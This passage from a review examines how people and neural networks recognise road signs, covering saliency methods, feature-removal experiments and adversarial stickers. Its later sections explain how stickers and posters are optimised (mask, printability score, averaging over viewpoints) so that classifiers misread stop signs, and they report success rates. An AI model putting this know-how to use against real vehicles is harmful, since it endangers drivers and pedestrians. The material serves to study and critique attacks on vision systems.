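Setting the machine's local contrast to zero on the clean sign lowers its total by 2.5, which is the right answer. On real images, a grey square used as a cover has edges of its own and may act like a sticker. Redundancy is a bigger problem. Suppose a classifier outputs "stop" if either the outline or the word is intact. Covering one at a time changes nothing, so both seem unimportant, although the classifier relies entirely on the pair. This matters for stop signs, which have many overlapping features. Kernel SHAP, which Sielemann and colleagues used, partly deals with redundancy by hiding many combinations of regions and fitting a weighted sum to the resulting scores. They used 1,000 samples per image on a 7-by-7 grid, which took a lot of computing time.

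Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. If a_i is the activity of a unit and w_ij is the strength of its connection to unit j in the layer above, the unit receives this share:

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj] · R_j

Each unit passes down everything it receives, so the pixels' shares add up to the score, apart from what goes to constants such as b. For the machine and the stickered sign, the shares are 1.5, 1.5, 0.25, 0 and −5, which add up to −1.75. In a real network, however, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the shares very large. Practitioners prevent this by adding a small constant or by treating positive and negative contributions separately, but these variants can produce different maps of the same network.

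Grad-CAM works with a network's last convolutional layer, which holds a set of small feature maps A¹, A², and so on. It first averages the gradient over each map's Z positions, and then uses the averages to weight the maps:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_uv ∂y_c / ∂A^k_uv

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Grad-CAM then enlarges the result to the size of the image, which makes it blurry. In the network that won the German competition, the final maps measured 3 by 3, so Grad-CAM applied to them could divide a sign into only nine cells. *Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, 2021) points out that the method also assumes that each feature map corresponds to some concept.

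The ReLU step can hide the feature that mattered most. A map of this kind for "stop" on the stickered sign would show the outline, the colour and a trace of the word, but not the −5 from local contrast, which decided the outcome. To find it, an investigator would have to draw the map for the class the classifier wrongly chose.

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) adapts Grad-CAM to explain why a network chose class P rather than class Q. It replaces the score y_c with a loss J(P, Q), which measures how far the network's output for the image is from the answer Q. This method produced the map of the stop sign's corner. For another contrast in the same dataset, it highlighted where a no-right-turn sign lacks the bottom part of an arrow. The important part of a sign therefore depends on the choice of Q.

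### Why an importance map can mislead

A saliency map locates a feature without identifying it. Highlighting along the rim of a stop sign could mean that the network uses the octagonal shape, the boundary between red and sky, or a pattern of tiny edges that drivers don't notice.

An importance map that highlights the area around a sign may come from a classifier that uses the sign's shape, as a person does, though engineers often treat importance outside the sign as a symptom of bad training. Sielemann and colleagues compared networks trained on signs of all shapes with networks trained on one shape only. For triangular signs, the share of importance that fell on the sign itself rose from 58% to 66% in one network when it had only triangles to tell apart. They suggest this is probably because a network has to compare a sign with its background to detect the outline, and the outline is useless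 when every sign has the same one.

This affects how to read the Grad-CAM maps that Zhao and colleagues made for their worldwide collection of signs. The maps highlighted digits, outlines and symbols for their strongest convolutional networks, but often incomplete or peripheral regions for their lightweight ones. The lightweight networks may well have learned worse features, but the maps alone cannot establish that.

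Different methods can also rank the same networks in opposite orders. Sielemann and colleagues measured the share of importance that fell on the sign in two networks of the same family, both trained on random backgrounds. The share was 66% for the larger network and 64% for the smaller when measured with Kernel SHAP, but 55% and 82% with Grad-CAM. Anyone who trains a network to match a map of human importance has to choose one of these methods first, and the choice may affect what the training achieves.

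Some saliency maps hardly depend on the model. The 2018 paper on sanity checks proposed testing for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, or training it on random labels, to see whether the map changes. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed. Most of the others still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero when the network had been trained on random labels and could only guess.

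Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that some of these failures may come from the test images rather than the methods. For example, a picture containing only a digit has little else to highlight. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised test that uses images with several objects or partial objects. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, failed the original test but passes this one. This makes the 2018 findings about particular methods less certain, but it is not evidence that their maps can be trusted.

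A better test uses a model whose reasoning the experimenter already knows. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) did this with pictures of text and boxes. The saliency methods did worse when the plain black background was replaced with photographs of baseball stadiums, which are no more cluttered than real roads. All fell far short of the required score, even when the model's reasoning was simple.

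Maps can also make a model seem to rely on the object more than it does. *Lost in Context* (2024) gives the example of a picture in which the map highlights a sofa, although the surroundings influence the model towards "lakeside". *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) compared Grad-CAM maps with a direct measure of sensitivity, which adds noise to the object or its background and records the effect. The maps overlapped the object about equally in all the models, although the models' measured sensitivity differed greatly.

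AlRegib and Prabhushankar counted ten methods whose developers had relied on people's judgement of the maps. Only three had run randomised trials, and the other seven papers showed images that the researchers may have picked themselves. Maps are useful for guessing which features a network uses, and an experimenter can then check a guess by changing the feature.

### Removing features and the dispute over texture

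One way to check is to remove a feature from many images and see how much accuracy is left:

relative accuracy = accuracy without the feature / accuracy on the original images

Removing a feature from test images measures its weight in a classifier that has already been trained. Temel and colleagues removed colour from their test images and found that classifiers trained on colour images lost at least 10% of their accuracy in the most severe condition. Removing a feature before training measures how well other features can replace it, which they can sometimes do even when the feature has a large weight in classifiers trained with it. The New York University team in the German competition discarded colour before training and lost very little accuracy.

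The other approach is to set features against each other. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. They showed a cat with elephant skin to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of everyday photographs. Its top three answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri, a kind of lemur (26.4%), and black swan (9.6%). People mostly went by shape. The researchers scored each reader by its shape bias:

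shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

They concluded that such networks are strongly biased towards texture, and that retraining the same design on images with altered textures could make it rely more on shape. For years this was the usual account of how networks and people differ.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that in tests setting shape against texture, the texture often filled the background as well as the object, and included colour and bits of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Such tests also show which feature determines the answer when two conflict, which is not necessarily the one a person or classifier needs to recognise an ordinary picture.

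They therefore removed features one at a time from 800 photographs in 16 classes. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. Nine large squares break up the overall outline, while 36 small ones also break up parts such as a wheel or an ear. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of names. The researchers gave the same pictures to 12 networks. The table gives relative accuracy for people and three of the networks, in per cent:

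| | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Scrambling the small parts of an image reduced the basic network's accuracy far more than smoothing the image's textures did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

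The size of that gap is doubtful because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, at similar settings, smoothing left about half the fine texture, while shuffling into 36 squares removed more than four fifths of the shape information. Shuffling also adds false edges. Comparing people and networks under the same treatment is safer. With smoothing, the basic network lost 20.5% of its accuracy and people lost 2.1%, so the network depended on texture about ten times as much as people did. On this evidence, the older claim was wrong about the network's main feature but right that networks of that kind rely on texture more than people do.

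Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find further faults in the conflict test. When 88 people tried to name the textures in its images, they agreed poorly with one another (a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). The shape bias score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Using cleaner images and a score based on how high the correct class ranks among all the network's answers, the researchers put ResNet-50's texture preference at 0.49, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test. They also criticise Burgert and colleagues for relying on ratios and for not fully accounting for low-level texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses the conflict test and repeats the original finding, though with large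 differences between kinds of object.

None of these experiments used road signs, and the results may not apply to them. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. A printed sign has flat colours and little texture. The findings on local shape seem more relevant to signs, since the slanted corner in the Georgia Tech dataset is a local shape feature.

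### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues offer a different way to sort features, by how easily an attacker can reverse them. In their two-class notation, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of [y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ:

average of [minimum over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

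A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is predictive but fragile. Local contrast is such a feature in the invented example, because its value is 1 on a clean stop sign and −2 when the sign has a sticker on it. Ordinary training applies only the first test.

To show that such features exist in real data, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each picture very slightly so that a standard network gave a particular wrong answer, then relabelled the picture with that answer. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

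The new network got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a second version, each class had its own fixed wrong label, so that every dog was labelled a cat. The features people could see in those pictures now pointed to the wrong class, so a network that used only those features should have done worse than chance, but the new network got 43.7% right. The slight changes must have contained something that distinguishes cats in ordinary photographs, although people do not notice it.

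They also ran the experiment in reverse. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on perturbed images with their correct labels. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures then produced a network that resisted attacks fairly well. However, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that accuracy on natural images fell once the fragile features were gone.

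The theory also explains transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one model fools a different model. Two networks that learn from similar pictures are likely to pick up the same fragile features, so a change that reverses those features misleads both. In the experiments, perturbations from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned best from the mislabelled pictures.

Fragile features do not explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher built perturbations that fool one network without using any feature a second network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights.

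Whether a feature is fragile also depends on the set of permitted changes Δ. Ilyas and colleagues allowed faint changes across the whole picture, which leave large letters readable. A sticker changes a small area completely. If Δ includes pasting a new word over the old one, the word STOP is also a fragile feature, and the person in the invented example is the one who relies on that word.

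## Experiments that compare the features people and machines depend on

Researchers can remove a feature and measure the loss in recognition with people as well as with machines. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 100 people and a detector on pictures of stop signs that lacked particular features. They wanted to design posters that a car would recognise as a stop sign but a driver would not, and they also tested the posters on production cars.

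They made the pictures with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image matching a written description. They started with the description of an ordinary stop sign, removed its outline, colour, wording or surface pattern, or all four, and made three pictures of each version. They checked by eye that the removed features were gone and the others remained. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) had earlier shown 82 people similar pictures, such as stop signs that were square or blue, or had "hello" or a checkerboard painted on them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which people or the detector reported a stop sign.

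| Feature removed or changed | People (2025) | Detector (2025) | People (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 35 | 62 | 19 |
| Colour | 28 | 69 | 11 |
| Wording | 19 | 82 | 7 |
| Surface pattern | 37 | 71 | 25 |
| All four | 16 | 54 | 8 |

In the 2025 results, wording mattered most to people and least to the detector. When the wording was removed, people lost only three more points if the other three features were removed as well. The detector lost most when the outline was missing. Ma and colleagues write that removing outline or colour "significantly increases" the detector's rate, but those removals gave its two lowest rates for any single feature. Their explanation has the direction backwards, although their conclusion that the detector relies more on outline and colour than on wording fits the numbers.

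The result for people is more reliable than the result for machines. Both studies put the four features in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24, although two researchers worked on both. The order is specific to stop signs. When Sato and colleagues changed the outline of a fire hydrant, only 1% of people still saw a hydrant, but 48% did when its surface pattern changed. Neither team showed people any other kind of road sign. Each version had only three pictures, so one unusual picture could change a result considerably.

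### Why this was not a clean removal test

An ideal test would remove one feature from a stop sign and change nothing else. Ma and colleagues also used a program to adjust each picture repeatedly, raising the detector's confidence that it was a stop sign. The 82% therefore measures how well the program could make up for the missing wording, using whatever patterns the detector responds to. When the researchers left out this step in a separate test, the detection rate fell from 82.2% to 0.9%. That drop may overstate the effect of the adjustments, because the rest of the procedure made the picture look more like its new decoration and less like a stop sign. Even so, the detector's results in the table clearly depend heavily on these adjustments.

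Their other results suggest that detectors do use the word. They took pictures made by Sato and colleagues' method, which has no tuning step, shrank and tilted them, and pasted them into ordinary scenes. Averaged over eight detectors, the detection rate was 45.8% for pictures with the word STOP and 15.3% for pictures without it. The corresponding rates for people were 68% and 26%, so leaving out the word reduced detectors' and people's rates by a similar proportion. Sato and colleagues, however, report a rate of 88% across five detectors for pictures with altered wording from one image generator. Detectors can evidently recognise a sign without the word when the rest of the picture is strong enough, but this result does not show that they ignore the word.

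Sato and colleagues suspected that when all four features are altered, detectors respond to the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues had described. They trained one classifier on ordinary crops and another on crops rebuilt to keep mainly robust features. Both recognised 93% of ordinary generated stop signs. With all four features altered, the ordinary classifier still recognised 78% and the robust-feature classifier 61%. Fragile features probably explain part of the ordinary classifier's success, but the gap between the classifiers ranged from 36 points to 6 depending on the image generator. The robust-feature classifier still recognised most of the altered signs, so the pictures must also have kept some robust evidence of a stop sign.

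The figures for people are also puzzling. Only 37% of answers were "stop sign" when just the surface pattern had been removed, although such a picture should still show a red octagon with STOP on it. In a separate survey of 121 people, 90% recognised an ordinary stop sign. Perhaps the tuning changed more than the named feature. The wording of the question may also have lowered the 37% figure. Ma and colleagues asked the 121 people whether the picture contained a "real" stop sign, a question taken from the 2023 study, and may have asked the same thing in this experiment. Someone can easily read a blue stop sign and still answer that it is not a real one. In 2023, people said yes to only 65% of genuine photographs.

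### Rules for a fair comparison

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) offer a checklist for experiments like these in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Researchers should try to isolate one property at a time and should match the conditions for people and machines as closely as they can. They should not assume that a method that works is the only one that could, and they should test whether a finding holds for other images and tasks. They should also watch for their own human bias when designing and interpreting the experiment.

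Funke and colleagues' best example concerns the choice of images. Earlier researchers had cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object, and recognition fell suddenly at the last step. The "recognition gap" is the drop in recognition between one crop and the next smaller one, so if 90% of people recognise the first and 20% recognise the second, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for machines, so the researchers concluded that machines lacked features people rely on. But people's answers had determined which crops to use. When Funke and colleagues let a network find its own smallest recognisable crops, its gap was 0.99. The network was of an unusual kind that sees only small patches, so the exact figure may not apply to others, but the original difference clearly depended on whose responses determined the crops.

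The stop-sign studies have the same problem in reverse. Ma and colleagues used a detector to tune their pictures, and Sato and colleagues showed people only pictures that had fooled at least one detector. Some of the gap between people and machines therefore came from how the pictures were made and selected. A matched experiment would also include pictures tuned to look like stop signs to people.

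The tasks also differed. People answered yes or no, while a detector reports a sign when its confidence passes a threshold, which Sato and colleagues set at 0.5. A lower threshold would tend to raise every figure in the detector's column, and less suspicious participants would raise the figures in the human column. Comparing how the features rank within each column is therefore safer than comparing 19% with 82%.

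Viewing conditions can also affect whether people or models score higher. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, tested 153 people and 20 models that answer written questions about images. People got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% right when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. Thirteen models scored higher than people in the first condition, but only six did in the second. On one set of questions about small details, people reached at most 60.6%, compared with a published human score of 98.95%, perhaps because they could not make out the details on a screen of fixed size. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, setting no time limit and allowing people to zoom in on fine detail. Drivers fall between the two timing conditions, since they know roughly what to look for but have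 only a few seconds.

Even a fair test can leave the machine's method unclear. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it got 99.95% right, compared with 88.4% for people. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, so the high score did not show that it had learned what a closed outline is. A second network, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still got close to 90%, because it could usually identify an open outline from the loose end of a short line. The first network seems to have used something else, since it correctly classified some pictures on which the second one failed. A detector that does badly without a stop sign's outline may therefore depend on a few local edges rather than on the octagon as a whole.

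### Inverting the colours of German signs

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, used a much simpler alteration. They turned pictures from the German benchmark into photographic negatives by replacing every pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x. White becomes black, red becomes cyan and blue becomes yellow, but every outline, digit and pictogram stays where it was. The table gives the percentage of signs classified correctly by people and by a network trained on normal pictures:

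| | Colour | Colour, inverted | Greyscale | Greyscale, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.48 | 97.31 | 98.00 | 96.41 |
| Network | 98.54 | 12.66 | 98.12 | 12.29 |

The network and the people were almost equally accurate on normal pictures. On the altered pictures, the network's accuracy fell by 86 percentage points, while people's fell by about one. Random guessing would score about 3.8%.

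The greyscale results show that hue was not the main problem. Greyscale pictures have no hue to invert, and the network failed on them just as badly. It must have depended on which parts of a sign are light and which are dark, and the arithmetic of a filter suggests why. A filter with weights w responds to the pixels beneath it with the sum Σ wx. If the weights add up to zero, as they do in a filter that ignores overall brightness, inverting the picture gives:

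Σ w(1 − x) = Σ w − Σ wx = −Σ wx

Reversing the contrast changes the sign of a filter's response but not its size. Networks of this kind usually replace negative values with zero between layers, so a filter that responded strongly to a dark digit on a white background no longer responds when the digit is light and the background is dark.

By Funke and colleagues' standards, the images and the task were well matched between the people and the network. Both chose from the same classes, and nobody told the people that some pictures would be negatives. But only ten people took part, and they had a sheet of sample signs to compare with. The larger difference is in experience, since people have read light text on dark backgrounds all their lives, while the network was trained only on signs in their regulation colours.

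Other results from Hosseini and colleagues support this explanation. They trained similar networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles, which come in many colours, and the best network still got 47.9% of the negatives right, compared with 84.0% of the normal pictures. But the variety has to be of the right kind. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised 34.7% of negatives, but only 12.4% after the researchers added shifted and mirrored copies to its training set. A sign classifier can learn to read negatives if it is trained on them, so the experiment shows a gap in ordinary training rather than a limit on what networks can learn. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with current models, many of which have trained on far more varied pictures.

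People may also have adapted to the loss of colour. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a person who realises the colours are wrong looks for whatever feature best separates that sign from the others. Only one German sign is an octagon, so people can identify a stop sign of any colour by its outline. To identify a round sign, they need its digit or pictogram. On this account, people change how much they rely on each feature from one picture to the next, while the network applies the filters it has already learned.

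### Warped and tinted animals

It is hard to give people and networks equal experience, but van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, made a serious attempt. They taught 65 people and three networks to tell apart seven kinds of primate from the same 105 photographs. They then tested both on new photographs, some twisted into a swirl and some tinted red, green or blue. People and networks had to choose one of the seven names. The percentages correct, with medians for the 63 people in the analysis, were:

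| | Normal | Slight swirl | Medium swirl | Strong swirl | Tinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 61.9 | 81.0 |
| AlexNet | 76.2 | 66.7 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 38.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.0 | 76.2 | 52.4 | 28.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 28.6 | 23.8 |

People and networks both did worse as the swirl grew stronger. The tint produced a bigger gap between them, lowering people's scores by about 5 points and the networks' scores by between 29 and 52.

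The people and the networks were not fully matched. All three networks had already trained on more than a million photographs from the collection that supplied the primates, and people could take as long as they liked over each answer. Each condition also had only 21 pictures, so the scores on tinted pictures represent five correct answers for ResNet-50 and eleven for GoogLeNet. The difference between those two networks is as large as the difference between GoogLeNet and people, so the results are a poor basis for generalising about how networks handle colour.

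Before van Dyck and Gruber restricted the networks to the seven names, the networks often mislabelled swirled animals as "snail" or "coil" and green ones as "cucumber". The networks treated the alteration as a property of the object. People seem to separate the alteration from the object, perhaps because they are used to coloured light. A driver does something similar when recognising a stop sign that looks orange at sunset.

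In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) found that people's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. People were more accurate overall, even after the networks had trained on distorted pictures. People's errors did not correlate significantly with the networks' errors, but people made so few that the comparison is weak. Van Dyck and Gruber also found little correlation in most conditions.

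All these networks are now old, and newer ones are probably more robust. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, removing colour hurt CLIP much less than it hurt a basic ResNet-50. Current models may also share more of people's mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared each model's errors with those of the majority of people, and the best matches reached a kappa of about 0.4, where zero is the agreement expected by chance. One person's agreement with the majority of the others was 0.63. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 81.0% for people, and its errors still overlapped most with those of people who had read the question first and taken their time. The pictures were ordinary, however, so we cannot tell from these results how current models cope with a tinted or inverted sign.

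### Collecting maps of what people need to see

Removal experiments test features the researcher has already thought of. Importance maps avoid this by letting people pick out the important parts of a picture themselves. In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) collected such maps with an online game called Clicktionary.

Two strangers play together. The "teacher" sees a photograph, and the "student" sees a blank square and has to type the name of the object. The teacher moves a mouse over the photograph, and patches of 18 by 18 pixels appear on the student's screen until the student gets the answer. A pair scores better by using fewer patches, so the teacher has a reason to start with the most useful part. The patches appear at irregular intervals, and each must lie close to the one before. This stops teachers from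 scattering patches around the picture or drawing the object's shape with them. If B_n(p) is the number of patches that pair n placed over pixel p, the map for N pairs is the average:

M(p) = [B₁(p) + B₂(p) + … + B_N(p)] / N

The researchers tested whether players agreed by repeatedly splitting them into two random groups and correlating the groups' maps. A correlation of 1 would mean both groups ranked the pixels in the same order. The correlations were 0.88 with 46 players, 0.79 with 14 and 0.85 with 12. The maps hardly matched predictions of where people look, so they record something different from what draws people's gaze.

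The human maps also matched a network's maps poorly. The researchers used three methods to draw maps for VGG16, a standard network of the time. The correlation with the human maps was 0.33 for layer-wise relevance propagation, 0.03 for a gradient-style sensitivity map, and 0.10 or less for class activation mapping, a relative of Grad-CAM. Because the network was the same each time, the size of the disagreement depends heavily on the method. Even the highest correlation is less than half of the agreement between groups of people, but some of the shortfall may come from the map and not from the network.

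The two kinds of map also measure different things. The network's maps divide up the evidence in a complete picture. The game records what one person thinks will help another, and it stops as soon as the student can name the object. With a stop sign, a sensible teacher would probably uncover the letters first, and the student might answer after two or three of them. The map would then show nothing at the rim, although people also recognise the sign by its octagon. People may therefore use features that are missing from the map because the student didn't need them in that game. Linsley and colleagues used photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, so the stop sign example is a guess about how people would play with road signs.

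A few thousand rounds of a two-player game produce too few maps to train a network, so Linsley and colleagues set up a successor, ClickMe, to collect a larger and more varied set. A later method, the neural harmonizer, trains networks to match the maps people produced in ClickMe.

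## Stickers and posters designed to mislead classifiers

A few stickers can mislead a sign classifier, even when they leave the outline, the colour and most of the word untouched. The best-known success rates are high, but they come from small networks and favourable test conditions, and later tests have produced very different rates.

### Why a small patch can outweigh the rest of a sign

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) studied why small patches mislead ResNet-50, the standard network for classifying everyday photographs. When they replaced 3% of the pixels in each photograph with a computed pattern, the network misclassified 99.9% of them. They traced these errors to two aspects of the network's design.

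A patch in one part of a photograph can affect most of the final features that ResNet-50 computes. The network computes these features on a coarse grid, and each grid position draws on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the photograph itself. The patch still affects the nearest positions most. The researchers checked how far the effect spreads by classifying photographs from each position alone. On a set with ten classes, 15.3% of positions gave the wrong class for clean photographs and 56.4% did for attacked ones.

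That still left 43.6% of positions with the right class, yet the network as a whole got 99.1% of these photographs wrong. The other aspect explains why: the network averages the scores from all positions instead of counting votes. If s_c(i) is the score for class c at position i, and there are N positions:

score of class c = [s_c(1) + s_c(2) + … + s_c(N)] / N

This formula doesn't limit the size of any single term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 49 positions gives "stop" a score of 4 and "speed limit" a score of 1. A patch then changes five positions so that each gives "stop" 0 and "speed limit" 40. The average for "stop" falls to 3.6 and the average for "speed limit" rises to 5.0. The classifier therefore outputs "speed limit", even though "stop" still scores higher at 44 of the 49 positions. Xiang and colleagues found such extreme values for the wrong class in their attacked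 photographs.

LISA-CNN, the small network that misread the stickered stop sign, ends in a weighted sum instead of a plain average, but one very large term can dominate a weighted sum too. Signs also give a defence less usable information than most objects do. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) points out that a small symbol in the centre often decides a sign's class, so a defence that blanks out a possible patch may blank out that symbol as well.

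### The objective behind the stop-sign stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed the stickers that made LISA-CNN label a stop sign Speed Limit 45. Earlier attacks mostly altered image files. A real sign is harder to attack because its image changes with distance and angle, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker has no control over the background. The researchers built these limits into a single objective. They looked for the perturbation δ that minimises:

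λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*)

M is a mask, a grid with ones where the perturbation may change the sign and zeros everywhere else, so the changes stay on the sign. The bars denote the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily the first term penalises it.

NPS is the non-printability score, which other researchers had devised for printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition. It adds up a penalty for each colour p in the perturbation by multiplying that colour's distances from all the printable colours q:

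NPS = Σ_p Π_q |p − q|

If p matches any printable colour, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. Only colours the printer cannot produce add to the score.

The last term pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer. Each x_i is an image of the sign, f is the classifier and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The loss J is small when the classifier gives y* a high probability. T_i turns, shrinks or shifts the perturbation along with the sign in image i. The term is an average over many images, so one fixed set of stickers has to work from many distances and angles.

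*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls this averaging Expectation Over Transformation. Suppose the loss is J = −ln p, where p is the probability of the wrong answer. A perturbation that reaches p = 0.99 from one viewpoint and 0.05 from four others has an average loss of 2.4. One that reaches 0.6 from all five has an average loss of 0.5, so minimising the average loss favours the second perturbation. The photographs of the real sign fit this pattern, with the classifier's confidence in Speed Limit 45 between 37% and 79% from every position. "Stop" was its second choice in 13 of 15 photographs, which shows that the stickers had outweighed the evidence for a stop sign without removing it.

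Eykholt and colleagues averaged over real photographs of signs as well as computer-made variations, because they expected artificial changes to miss some physical effects. Later evidence supports this expectation. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt real places as three-dimensional computer models, fixed a patch to an object in each, and rendered the scene from many viewpoints. Across seven scenes, this method predicted the success rate of printed patches with 99.3% consistency, compared with 93.5% for the usual shortcut of pasting a warped patch onto a flat image. For close views from the side, the shortcut could predict high success when the real patch almost never worked.

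In their tests, patches often worked from the viewpoint they were made for and failed outside a narrow range around it. Averaging over realistic changes of viewpoint widened that range. The printability score mainly affected how well the patch would print, and limiting the size of the change barely narrowed the range. The tests covered everyday objects and street scenes, so the figures may not carry over to road signs, but averaging seems to be the part of the objective that matters most for physical attacks.

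The objective has no term for what a driver perceives. The size of a change in pixel values is at best a rough guide to how a person will react to it. The researchers accounted for people only in the shape of the mask, which they drew to resemble graffiti.

### The stationary and drive-by tests

Eykholt and colleagues tested the altered signs in two stages. In the stationary test, they photographed each sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, and drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They then classified every tenth frame, reasoning that a car would probably sample frames and take a majority vote.

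The attack success rate is the share of trials in which a perturbation produces the intended error. The researchers left out any position from which the classifier misread the clean sign:

success rate = (positions where the clean sign is read correctly and the altered sign as y*) / (positions where the clean sign is read correctly)

They attacked two networks of their own, LISA-CNN and a larger one trained on German signs. The success rates, in per cent, were:

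| Alteration | Network | Intended error | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers like abstract art on a stop sign | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 100 | 84.8 |
| Stickers like graffiti lettering on a stop sign | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7 | – |
| Poster of a right-turn sign with a faded arrow | LISA | Stop | 73.3 | – |
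| Stickers like abstract art on a stop sign | German | Speed Limit 80 | 80 | 87.5 |

The stationary rates match the individual results in the paper. For example, the German network classified the sign as Speed Limit 80 from 12 of the 15 positions, as "stop" from two and as "keep right" from one. But 15 photographs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the results from each position were independent, stickers that worked 85% of the time would still succeed from all 15 about one time in eleven.

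How the researchers cropped the images matters more. They cropped every image by hand to match the clean images used to compute the stickers, which no car could do. When they repeated the test with partly random crops, the rate of the intended error fell to 70% for the LISA network and 60% for the German one, but the rate of errors of any kind was still 90% and 100%. Random cropping therefore made it harder for an attacker to choose which wrong answer the network gave. It did little to restore the right answer, and missing a stop sign is dangerous whatever the car reads instead.

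The researchers had no German stop signs to photograph, so they replaced the stop signs in the German network's training and test data with American ones. The network scored 95.7% on the resulting test set, well below the 98.84% that people averaged on the original benchmark. However, the attack also worked beyond these weak sign networks. A sticker on a microwave caused Inception-v3, a general-purpose network, to classify it as a phone in 90% of photographs.

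Later researchers have not always been able to repeat the whole method. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) used the published sticker positions for stop signs because the program that found them was not public.

### From hand-cropped images to detectors

The first serious objection to the stickers concerned the cropping. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports the test in which the stickers failed to fool two leading detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A detector cannot place its box around a sign very accurately, so a pattern that works for one exact crop may fail on another. The paper concluded that there was no evidence that any physical pattern could fool a detector under realistic changes of view.

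Such evidence appeared within a year. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) confirmed that the original perturbations were insufficient, then extended the method to make posters and stickers that caused a detector to ignore a stop sign. *ShapeShifter* (2018) similarly fooled the detector Faster R-CNN with large, obvious patterns. These results showed that detectors could be fooled, although the objection was right about the original stickers.

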